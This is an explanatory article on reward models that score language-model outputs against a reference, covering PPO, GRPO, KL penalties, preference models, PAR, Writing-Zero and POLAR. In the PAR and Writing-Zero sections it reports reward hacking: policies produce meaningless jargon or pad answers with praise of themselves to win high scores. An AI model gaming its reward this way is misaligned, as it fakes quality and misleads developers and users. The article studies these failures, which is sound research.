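# Reward Models That Score Language Model Outputs Relative to a Reference

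## Policies, reward models and the meanings of "reference"

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in building a language model. By then the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, and usually also to copy example answers that people wrote. In this stage the model writes its own answers. A scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns only through the reward at this stage, so a fault in the scorer can cause a fault in the model.

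For open-ended tasks, the scorer is often a reward model, a second neural network that developers train to score answers. The classical kind takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score, using a standard of quality learned from human preference labels. A newer kind also takes a reference, which is an answer to the same prompt from a person or model whose behaviour the developers want, and scores the new answer by comparing it with the reference. The main example is POLAR, which Dou, Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University introduced in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). Both kinds work in the same training loop.

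### One prompt through a training step

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a sample prompt for a short story about a bear that visits the beach, befriends a seal and goes home. This prompt can serve as an example for the whole loop.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole output. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt is called a policy. A trajectory is one complete output sampled from the policy, including any reasoning and tool calls before the answer.

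Suppose the policy writes four stories for the same prompt and the reward model scores them 1.7, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.8. The training algorithm still has to compare each score with the policy's usual score on that prompt. The difference is called the advantage, and the two common algorithms estimate it differently.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains another network, the value function, to predict future reward. The advantage is roughly how much the actual reward exceeds that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points to two drawbacks of the value function. It is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes up a lot of memory. It is also hard to train to be accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

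The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value function and uses the other samples as the yardstick. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The four stories have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.92, so their advantages are 1.31, 0.44, −0.33 and −1.41. Every token in a story gets that story's advantage. (The mean includes the story itself. Measuring each story against the mean of the other three would only stretch the differences by a factor of 4/3.)

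From here, PPO and GRPO work in nearly the same way. For each token, they compute the ratio of its probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that generated the story. They raise that ratio where the advantage is positive and lower it where the advantage is negative. Clipping limits the incentive for large changes. With the clipping parameter at 0.2, a common setting, raising a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value, or lowering it below 0.8 times, brings no further gain in the objective. The updated policy then generates new stories, and the cycle repeats.

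GRPO needs many samples per prompt because it calculates each trajectory's advantage entirely relative to the others in its group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that practitioners often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. The DeepSeekMath team drew 64 per question, and their 7-billion-parameter model's score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

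The update depends only on the differences between scores within the group. Adding 100 to all four scores doesn't change the update, and if all four stories get the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### The KL penalty and the policy it leads to

A policy that chases reward and nothing else will drift towards whatever the scorer happens to overrate. The standard guard is to charge it for moving away from the initial policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

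E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_init(·|x) )

where x is a prompt, y a trajectory sampled from the policy π, and r the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes them than the initial policy did. It is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward token by token, while GRPO puts it straight into the loss, which keeps it out of the advantages.

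This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_init(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on learning from preferences without a separate reward model, gives a short derivation. It writes the KL term as an average log ratio, divides the objective by −β so that maximising becomes minimising, and absorbs the reward into the denominator of the ratio as the factor exp(r/β). The result is the KL divergence between π and π*, minus log Z(x). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = π*.

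Training reweights the initial policy. The scores of the two best bear stories differ by 0.8, so with β at 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the better one against the other by e^1.6, about 5. With β at 0.1, the factor is e^8, close to 3,000. A story with zero probability under the initial policy stays at zero whatever its reward, and a very unlikely one needs a very large reward to become common. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the trained policy, because the constant cancels out in Z.

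The solution assumes that the policy can take any distribution, which is only approximately true of a real network trained for a limited time. GRPO also rescales the rewards for each prompt, so the formula does not apply exactly to its raw scores. The formula is still the best short description of how a reward changes a policy. It can also be solved for the reward, up to a constant, that would turn a given initial policy into a desired one. Dou and colleagues base their argument on this inversion.

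### Reward models trained on preferences

A reward model produced the bear story's scores, and the standard method for building one comes from Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was first used to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and then to summarise text. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to the broad mix of requests that customers sent to GPT-3.

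Contractors first wrote good example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these. This supervised model became the initial policy. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse output.

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model. The researchers removed the final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, and had the network output a single number instead. To get from pairs to numbers they relied on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of one output being preferred to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

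P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A gap of 0.8, as between the two best stories, means the model predicts that a labeller would choose the higher-scoring one 69% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. For that pair, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller chooses the higher-scoring story and 1.17 if not. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss.

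The loss depends only on score differences, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero. After training, though, the model takes one prompt and one story and returns a number, with no need for a second output. Dou and colleagues therefore call the approach "absolute preference modeling", even though its training data consists of comparisons.

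Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

### What "reinforcement fine-tuning" has meant

Some tasks need no learned reward model. In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at ByteDance Research trained models on mathematics problems with known answers, a method they called "reinforced fine-tuning". In one problem, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour works for 50 minutes, and the known answer is 10. After a short supervised warm-up on worked solutions, the policy samples its own solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The reward is 1 for a match, 0.1 for a wrong number and 0 for no answer, and PPO uses these rewards to update the policy. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLLAMA scored 53.3% with this method and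 43.6% with supervised fine-tuning. Both used the same training questions and solutions written in ordinary language.

The name was later used differently. *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on autonomous agents, uses "reinforced fine-tuning (RFT)" for methods that sample many outputs, keep those that a reward model or verifier rates well, and run ordinary supervised training on them. Luong and colleagues had tested nearly the same method as a baseline, which they called self-training, and it reached only about 45% in the comparison above. One difference from PPO is that filtering discards wrong answers instead of learning from them.

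In December 2024 OpenAI announced a research programme for "Reinforcement Fine-Tuning", aimed at tasks that are easy to grade against a correct answer. The Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* described the service as answer matching, and as extremely similar to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the general name for training against automatic checks. The following year OpenAI opened the service to verified organisations for one reasoning model, o4-mini, according to its *Fine-tuning updates*.

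A customer supplied prompts, usually with reference answers, and a grader. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, a grader compares the model's answer with the reference answer and returns a number between 0 and 1. It can test for an exact string, measure overlap in wording, run the customer's own Python code, or use another language model as a judge. The worked example in OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* is a questionnaire about a company's security policy. Half the reward comes from an exact match on "yes", "no" or "needs review". The other half comes from GPT-4o, which grades the model's explanation after reading the policy and a reference explanation. So the service could already score free text against a reference, but only through a prompted judge.

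OpenAI is now closing this kind of fine-tuning. The company stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and will accept no new training jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini, the only model the method supported, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. By November, the company's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included o4-mini. If the shutdown went ahead on time, existing customers can still start other fine-tuning jobs until January but already have no model for this kind.

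Dou and colleagues expand RFT as "Reinforcement Fine-tuning" in their paper, but as "Reference-based Fine-Tuning" in their conference slides, *Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025). The second name is arguably the better description. From here on, RFT means reinforcement learning on prompts paired with reference answers or outputs, where a grader scores each trajectory against them. This definition includes ReFT and the usual form of OpenAI's service but excludes the filtering methods.

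### Three things called "reference"

The word "reference" causes more trouble than the abbreviation, because papers in this area attach it to three different objects.

| Term used from here on | What it is | Where it enters training | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference output | An output for the same prompt, against which the scorer compares a trajectory | The reward | Reference answer, reference trajectory |
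| Target policy | The person or model that the reference outputs come from, and whose behaviour is wanted | Only through its outputs | "Reference policy" in the slides by Dou and colleagues |
| Initial policy | The model before reinforcement learning | The KL penalty | "Reference model", "reference policy", π_ref |

The names in the last row are by far the most common. *Direct Preference Optimization* uses "reference model"; *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, uses "reference policy"; and *DeepSeekMath* uses both. In the POLAR slides, the method is to "measure the relative distance between candidate and reference policies" and to reward closeness, but Dou and colleagues use "reference" for the target policy. The reward pulls the policy being trained towards that target, while the KL penalty holds it near the initial policy. A reader who assumed the usual meaning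 would think the policy scores best by remaining the model it was before training.

Someone who thinks of a reference as a model answer may mistake the "reference model" in GRPO for a teacher that the policy should imitate. It is only a stored copy of the policy's earlier weights. In the iterative version of GRPO, the DeepSeekMath team replaced that copy with the current policy at the start of every round, so "initial" there refers to the beginning of that round.

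Computing the KL penalty requires the initial policy's probability for each token, so that policy's weights must be available throughout training. But the reward needs only finished text from the target policy, which can therefore be a human writer, whose token probabilities nobody can compute.

The "relative" in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) refers to the other samples for the same prompt, and GRPO works equally well with rewards that involve no reference output. Dou and colleagues use π* for both the solution of the KL-penalised objective and the target policy. These are the same only if the reward is exactly the one that leads from the initial policy to the target. Here, π* means only the solution.

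### Where rules and labels run short

A rule can check the answer to the babysitting problem instantly. Code is nearly as easy to check because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, a unit test can accept many different correct programs. Nobody has a similar test for the bear story, and such open-ended requests are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. OpenAI advised using RFT where experts working independently arrive at the same answer, but good writers working independently would write different bear stories.

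Preference labels can be used to judge a story, but they take effort to collect and labellers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, trained them and wrote detailed instructions for each task. These labellers still agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The researchers considered this quite high, and it probably is for questions of taste, but it means that the label depends on who gave it in more than a quarter of comparisons. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

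Labels also become less useful as the policy improves, because it writes outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. DeepSeekMath warns that an old reward model may no longer be good enough to supervise the policy, and proposes continuing to train the reward model on fresh samples. If people provide the labels, each round of training requires paying for more.

Using a reference output instead requires one good story for the prompt, from a capable writer or a strong model. Ouyang and colleagues already had human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. They used these answers for supervised training and to set the zero of the reward scale, but did not give them to the reward model for comparison with new answers.

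## How absolute and relative rewards differ

Suppose Ouyang and colleagues had shown the reward model their human-written bear story every time it scored one of the policy's stories. The function would then have had one more input. An absolute preference reward model computes

r(x, y)

from a prompt x and a trajectory y. A relative reward is

r(x, y, y_ref)

where y_ref is the reference output. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, use nearly the same notation and call the two forms "reference-free" and "reference-based".

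There are two ways to include the reference output. The simpler way is to score both outputs separately with an absolute model and combine the scores, for instance as r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref). The other is to give both outputs to one network together. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the question and both answers, asks whether one is better than the other, and uses the probability of its "yes" or "no" as the reward. It runs the comparison in both orders and averages the results, so an answer compared with itself gets exactly 0.5.

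In all the methods described in this section, a trajectory earns more by beating the reference. POLAR instead rewards a trajectory for resembling it.

### What is absolute about an absolute score

Since the Bradley–Terry loss uses only score differences, adding an amount f(x) that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization* proves this for pairs and for longer rankings. Conversely, two reward functions that predict the same preferences for every pair can differ only by some f(x), because the log odds of a preference equal the score difference under the Bradley–Terry model. Preference data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant, which can be different for each prompt. If a bear story written for one prompt scores 1.7 and a soup recipe written for another scores 0.9, the training loss gives no reason to think the story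 is better, because scores are comparable only among outputs for the same prompt.

In practice the constants are not arbitrary. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and used each of six reward models to select the highest-scoring 30%. On human helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4, the selected sets averaged between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. The study then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the selected sets fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and more of the selected responses came from prompts where all the candidates were poor. The ratings also fell for the three models trained only on preference pairs, so their constants apparently carried useful information even though the training loss did not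 require it.

Reward models can be trained to make their scores more comparable across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that ties a prompt's mean score to the mean human rating of its responses. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the term were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%), but the set selected using their scores was rated 0.12 points lower. This difference matters for filtering a dataset, but much less for reinforcement learning, which compares outputs for the same prompt.

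Even for a single prompt, the scores can depend on which outputs the reward model was trained on. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward model scores each output alone, but implicitly relative to the distribution of outputs in its training data. If preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, enough data from any broad distribution would give the same scores up to an additive constant. Real preferences may not follow Bradley–Terry, in which case a different mix of training outputs can give different scores.

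The word "absolute" describes the model's criterion better than its numbers. Training stores the labellers' taste in the network's weights, and the network uses that taste to rank every later output. If most labellers liked long, lyrical stories, the model will tend to rank a lyrical bear story above a plain one, even for a parent who wants something plain to read aloud. Dou and colleagues argue that no list of criteria can solve this in general, because a criterion that ranks a set of responses often has an opposite that reverses the ranking. A network that reads a reference story alongside the candidates can in principle rank the plain candidate first when the reference is plain and the lyrical one first when the reference is lyrical. Subtracting the reference's score from each candidate's score can't do this, because both scores come from the same absolute model and the order of the candidates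 stays the same whatever the reference.

The contrast is smaller during a training run than it sounds. With one fixed reference per prompt, y_ref is itself determined by x, and the relative reward is

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y, y_ref(x))

which is an ordinary function of the prompt and the trajectory. PPO and GRPO can use it as they would any other reward, and the formula for the KL-penalised optimum holds with r̃ in place of r. If the training code draws references at random from a fixed source, the average over the draws is again a function of x and y, with some noise added. Someone who saw only the prompts, trajectories and rewards from such a run could not tell whether the scorer had used a reference. What a relative reward model offers is the ability to change the criterion between runs, or between prompts, by changing the reference and leaving the weights alone.

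### Subtracting a reference score

The simplest relative reward is r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref), where y_ref is a fixed reference output. The subtracted term is a function f(x) of the prompt alone, so it doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty. *PITA* (2025) applies the same argument when the reference is the policy's greedy output, produced by taking the most probable token at every step.

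The subtraction also cancels in group-relative advantages. Suppose four samples for a prompt score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.75, so their deviations from the mean are 1.25, 0.25, −0.25 and −1.25. Subtracting a reference score of 1.5 changes the rewards to 0.5, −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0. The mean falls to −0.75, but the deviations are unchanged. GRPO would therefore make the same update, and producing and scoring the reference would be wasted effort.

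Other algorithms can benefit from subtraction because it reduces noise. A basic policy-gradient method multiplies each output's reward by the gradient of that output's log probability. Because probabilities add up to one, this gradient averages to zero over the policy's outputs. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the average update, but it can make individual updates very noisy. If every reward lies between 99 and 101, each update raises the sampled output's probability by nearly the same large amount, and the method needs many samples to detect the small differences between rewards. Subtracting a value close to 100 removes most of this noise.

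If a reward model adds the same constant to the reward of every output for a prompt, PPO's value function subtracts that constant once it has learned what reward to expect for the prompt. Until then, part of the constant remains in the advantages. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a constant for each prompt can change PPO's policy update. The paper's algorithm samples two outputs for each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards, so the constant has no effect.

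### Contrastive rewards

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early use of subtraction in language model training. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers sampled up to five outputs per prompt from the supervised model and scored them with the reward model. During PPO, they subtracted the mean of those scores from each new output's score.

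The reported tests on Llama 7B show gains over ordinary PPO on every dataset, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the judge. On harmlessness prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, a combination of GPT-4 and human annotators preferred the contrastive version in 32.4% of cases and ordinary PPO in 14.7%, with ties in the rest. On the same dataset, the contrastive version won 54.4% of comparisons judged by one outside reward model and 77.2% of those judged by another.

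Subtraction doesn't change the optimum, so any gain from it must come from less noise or from something else in the set-up. Rescaling the rewards is one plausible source. Shen and colleagues found that PPO learned better without its usual step of dividing rewards by their running standard deviation. They dropped that step and multiplied the contrastive reward by a factor λ, the ratio between the running means of the original and contrastive rewards. Multiplying a reward by λ has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by λ, so rescaling changes how strongly the KL penalty constrains the policy. The published comparison doesn't separate this effect from that of subtraction.

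The paper's theoretical argument has a similar weakness. It treats rewards as either 0 or 1 and assumes that the reward model gives a bad answer 1 with probability c₀ and a good answer 0 with probability c₁. The theorem shows that the average contrastive reward for a prompt shrinks in proportion to 1 − c₀ − c₁, and the paper takes this to mean that training relies less on prompts where the reward model is unreliable. But the policy learns from the difference in reward between good and bad answers. Without any subtraction, a good answer gets 1 − c₁ on average and a bad one gets c₀, so the difference is already 1 − c₀ − c₁, and subtracting a baseline adds no further protection.

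### Squashing the difference

Applying a nonlinear function after subtracting the reference's score prevents that score from canceling. The usual choice is the sigmoid σ, the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the reward of each of the four samples above under σ, minus the group's mean reward, first with a strong reference that scores 1.5 and then with a weak one that scores −1.5.

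| Sample's score | Plain subtraction, any reference | Sigmoid, reference at 1.5 | Sigmoid, reference at −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| −0.5 | −1.25 | −0.23 | −0.15 |

In the original scores, the best sample leads the second by 1.0, and the worst trails the third by 1.0. The sigmoid is steep near zero and flat far from it. With either reference, the gap between the two worst samples becomes 0.15. The strong reference falls between the two best samples, so the gap between them is larger, at 0.24, and the best sample stands out most. All four samples comfortably beat the weak reference, so the gap between the two best shrinks to 0.05 and the worst sample stands out most.

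GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which restores the overall scale but leaves the relative spacing between samples unchanged. With the strong reference, the best sample's advantage is 1.50 and the worst sample's is −1.24. With the weak reference, they are 1.05 and −1.62. The ranking never changes because the sigmoid is an increasing function.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use this squashed difference, σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)), as the reward. They call it Preference As Reward (PAR) because, under the Bradley–Terry model, it is the reward model's predicted probability that a labeller would prefer the trajectory to the reference. With several references, PAR averages the probabilities.

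The references come from the supervised model, which is also the initial policy, so the score differences start close to zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and learning is fastest. As the policy improves, its rewards approach 1, and further increases in the raw score raise the reward less and less. This is deliberate, because very high scores are the least trustworthy. In the researchers' runs, the predicted preference tracked the judgments of an outside model, DeepSeek-V3, only up to about 0.8. They also argue that very large rewards are hard for PPO's value function to learn to predict.

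In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. They compared PAR with seven other remedies and with the raw score. The table lists some of these methods with their win rates against the supervised model after one pass through the data. The win rates were measured on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, and corrected for answer length.

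| Reward used in training | Uses reference scores | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | No | 0.0% |
| Log of the sigmoid, with a reference level at the 85th percentile of reference scores | Yes | 47.6% |
| Score from a model that averages the weights of five reward models | No | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | No | 67.0% |
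| PAR | Yes | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the policy learned to write text that the reward model scored highly but no one else liked. When asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, one such policy produced a stream of technical and cosmic words with almost no meaning. PAR avoided this, but so did some methods that use no reference. Rescaling rewards between the running minimum and maximum came within four points of PAR, which suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping rewards in a narrow range. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

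The reference still helps, since a sigmoid of the raw score, with nothing subtracted, did substantially worse than PAR. One reference worked about as well as ten, so the method needs little extra computation. When the researchers trained for a second pass, the win rates of rescaling and weight averaging declined while PAR's held up. Their theorem bounds the variance of the returns PPO has to predict by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their setting of 0.999, the bound is a million, which is far too loose to explain the stability they observed.

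PAR helped much less under GRPO. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the raw score fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the PAR version ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the version trained on the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the value function, which GRPO does not have.

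Xu and colleagues note that squashing also changes how much each prompt counts in training. When the policy already beats the reference by a wide margin, all rewards are near 1 and the advantages are tiny. Advantages are larger when the policy's outputs and the reference score similarly, so PPO learns mostly from those prompts. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which largely cancels this weighting across prompts and leaves only the change in how rewards are spaced within a group.

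Reference-based rewards also create a difficulty for PPO that absolute rewards don't, because the value function has to predict a reward that depends on y_ref, while the policy generates its output without access to y_ref. Xu and colleagues tried the value function with and without the reference as input. With the reference, it predicts the reward more accurately but relies on information the policy doesn't have. Without the reference, it lacks information it needs, and they trained this version on scores from a separate model that rates one output at a time and imitates the pairwise model. GRPO avoids the problem because it computes its baseline from the rewards of samples scored against the same reference.

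### Preferences that form a cycle

Subtraction and squashing both leave the outputs in the order that r(x, y) gives them. Some preferences have no such order. Suppose three groups of readers, equal in size, rank three bear stories A, B and C:

- the first group prefers A to B to C;
- the second prefers B to C to A;
- the third prefers C to A to B.

Each reader is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No function r(x, y) can always give the story the majority prefers a higher score, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). This is true with or without the Bradley–Terry assumption.

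A Bradley–Terry model trained on these readers' choices still produces scores. If the labellers compare each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three stories the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If they compare only A with B and B with C, the best fit puts A 0.69 above B and B 0.69 above C. The model then predicts that 80% of readers would choose A over C, when only a third would. The scores differ only because the labellers compared different sets of pairs, which is the dependence on training data that Munos and colleagues describe.

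Their own example shows how this can affect a policy. The preferences of three groups of people again form a cycle, but one group is very slightly smaller than the others. The reward model scores one output marginally higher, and a policy trained to maximise that score with no KL penalty produces that output every time. If the same group is very slightly larger instead, the policy always produces a different output. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs and predicts which one people would prefer. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, called a Nash equilibrium in game theory. For the three bear stories, that policy produces each story a third of the time.

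A relative reward from a network that reads both outputs can also represent the cycle, because its score for A can depend on which output A is compared with. But once the reference is fixed, the rewards put the three stories in an ordinary ranking. Suppose a story's reward is the share of readers who prefer it to the reference, with one half for a tie. If B is the reference, A earns 2/3, B earns 1/2 and C earns 1/3. If C is the reference, B comes first and A last. If A is the reference, C comes first and B last. The choice of reference therefore determines which story the policy learns to write. Averaging the reward over all three references gives each story 1/2, so the policy learns nothing from it.

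Researchers have not settled the old question of how common cycles are in human judgements. Cycles do occur in language models' judgements, which matters because many reward signals now come from language models acting as judges. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes cycles in models' forced choices between pairs of items. Its explanation is similar to the example of the three groups of readers, in that one model can mix several orderings that are each consistent.

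Comparing outputs directly with each other also takes a lot of computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that the number of comparisons needed to rank a set of candidates this way grows with the square of their number. Sixteen samples make 120 pairs, while comparing each sample with one outside reference takes only 16 comparisons, so a reference can be worth using for this reason alone.

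### References taken from the policy's own samples

The reference can also be one of the policy's own outputs. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Alibaba to write creatively in Chinese this way. For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of outputs, and the training code picks one at random as the reference. A language model judge then compares the reference with each of the others. For each comparison, the judge writes criteria suited to the prompt, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. An output earns +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 otherwise. These values serve as the advantages without further normalisation.

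This is the limit of squashing, where a step replaces the smooth curve. In the earlier example, if the sample scoring 0.5 is the reference, the two above it get +1 and the one below gets −1. If the best sample is the reference, no sample gets +1 and the update would push every output down. Jia and colleagues therefore discard prompts where too many rewards have the same sign. With 16 samples per group and a threshold of 0.6, they keep a prompt only if between 4 and 12 of the rewards are positive.

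When the reference is drawn at random from the policy's current outputs, an output's chance of earning +1 is the share of those outputs that it beats. The same story therefore earns less on average as the policy improves, so no fixed function r̃(x, y) describes the reward over a whole training run. The researchers considered using a good output from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy soon surpassed it. Once every sample beats the reference, every sample earns +1, and the judge's comparisons don't show which samples are better.

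To test the method, the researchers started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no instruction training. They trained one copy with the pairwise judge and another with GRPO and a scalar reward model, which rates each output on its own. On a test set of creative writing preferences, the pairwise judge picked the preferred text only 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the scalar model, which had learned from far more data. Yet the policy trained with the pairwise judge scored higher on the company's own set of writing prompts, at 3.84 compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the scalar model. The starting model scored 1.23.

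The scalar-trained policy's output had become largely unreadable. It also padded its answers with praise for how well they met the request. These passages averaged 417 in length, against 58 for the pairwise version. Yet the scalar-trained policy scored higher on the public WritingBench test, 8.87 against 8.29. Jia and colleagues attribute this to a weakness in the benchmark, which seems right given how the text read.

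The results are harder to attribute to relative rewards in particular, because the two runs differ in the type of judge, its training data and the algorithm as well as in the use of a reference. The company's own test also uses a scalar reward model for scoring. The gap was much smaller, 3.93 against 3.69, when both methods started from a model already trained on example answers. On 166 prompts, human raters preferred the pairwise policy 28 times and the scalar policy 18 times, with 120 ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven almost one time in five.

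In a cleaner comparison, Aggarwal and colleagues at Meta trained Qwen3-1.7B on everyday chat prompts with an untrained copy of the same model as the judge, and changed only how the judge assigned scores. When the judge rated each output alone, the trained policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 40.1%. It was 41.0% when one random output from the group served as a reference for the rest, and 43.9% when the judge compared all possible pairs. On the hard prompts of another benchmark, ArenaHard, the win rates were 5.3%, 6.3% and 8.5%. Without the length correction, however, the version with a single reference did worse on AlpacaEval than the one with no reference, 42.8% against 46.2%. One random reference therefore helped little here, while comparing all pairs gave clearer gains but required many more calls to the judge.

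## What a policy discriminator measures

POLAR gives a trajectory a high score when it resembles its reference in the sense that the same policy could plausibly have written both. Dou and colleagues call such a reward model a policy discriminator. They first train it on text from a large pool of language models, without anyone judging which text is better. They use human rankings only in a second, much smaller round of training.

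The argument that Dou and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 has four steps:

1. Under a KL penalty, the reward that leads to a given policy is β times the log ratio of that policy's probabilities to the initial policy's, plus a constant.
2. A reward therefore encodes a difference between two policies.
3. A network can learn to measure such differences from samples alone, with no human criterion.
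4. Closeness to a target policy can therefore serve as the reward.

The opening identity is exact. The weak point is the step from a probability ratio to a score for how similar two texts are, and working out how such a score affects a policy takes some arithmetic.

### Every policy is optimal for some reward

Solved for the reward, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives the reward that leads to a chosen target policy:

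r(x, y) = β log( π_target(y|x) / π_init(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the constant, which doesn't affect training. Suppose the initial policy answers a question "yes" or "no" equally often, and the target policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. With β at 1, the reward for "yes" must exceed the reward for "no" by ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, for training to end at exactly 90%.

With this reward, the training objective becomes a constant minus β · KL(π ‖ π_target), so maximising it brings the policy as close to the target as possible. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes all training with the objective's KL penalty as matching a distribution that the reward and the initial policy define together. Without the penalty, which contributes the logarithm of the current policy's own probability, the best policy would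 always answer "yes" instead of matching the target.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested how well the identity describes real networks. They trained 20 copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with GRPO, each on a different automatic reward such as formality or vocabulary diversity. The identity implies that a policy trained on a weighted sum of these rewards has a log ratio equal to the same weighted sum of the separate log ratios. They built 32 policies by this rule, adjusted the overall strength of the change, and compared them with policies trained on the summed rewards. In all 32 cases, the predicted policy was closer to the trained policy than the initial policy was, with a median KL divergence about a quarter as large. When they trained with Direct Preference Optimization on fixed outputs instead, the prediction was closer in only 13 of 32 cases.

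So the identity is a fair but rough guide to on-policy training. The 20 log ratios also varied along only about half as many independent directions as the 20 rewards, which means quite different rewards changed the model in overlapping ways.

It does follow that a reward encodes a difference between two policies. But this is true of both discriminators and reward models trained on preference labels, so it gives no reason to prefer either. The difference also depends on the initial policy. One that answers "yes" 20% of the time needs a lead of 3.58 to reach the same target, while one that already matches the target needs no lead. A discriminator that never sees the initial policy can't supply the right lead in every case.

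### From a ratio to a resemblance score

A standard way to estimate the ratio in the identity is to train a logistic classifier on samples. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) explains that a classifier trained to separate samples of one distribution, p, from samples of another, q, learns to compute log p − log q, given enough data. Outputs from the target and the initial policy would therefore be enough to recover the reward. But developers would need many outputs from the target, and a new classifier for every pair of policies. Dou and colleagues want one network that works for any target, given as little as a single output from it.

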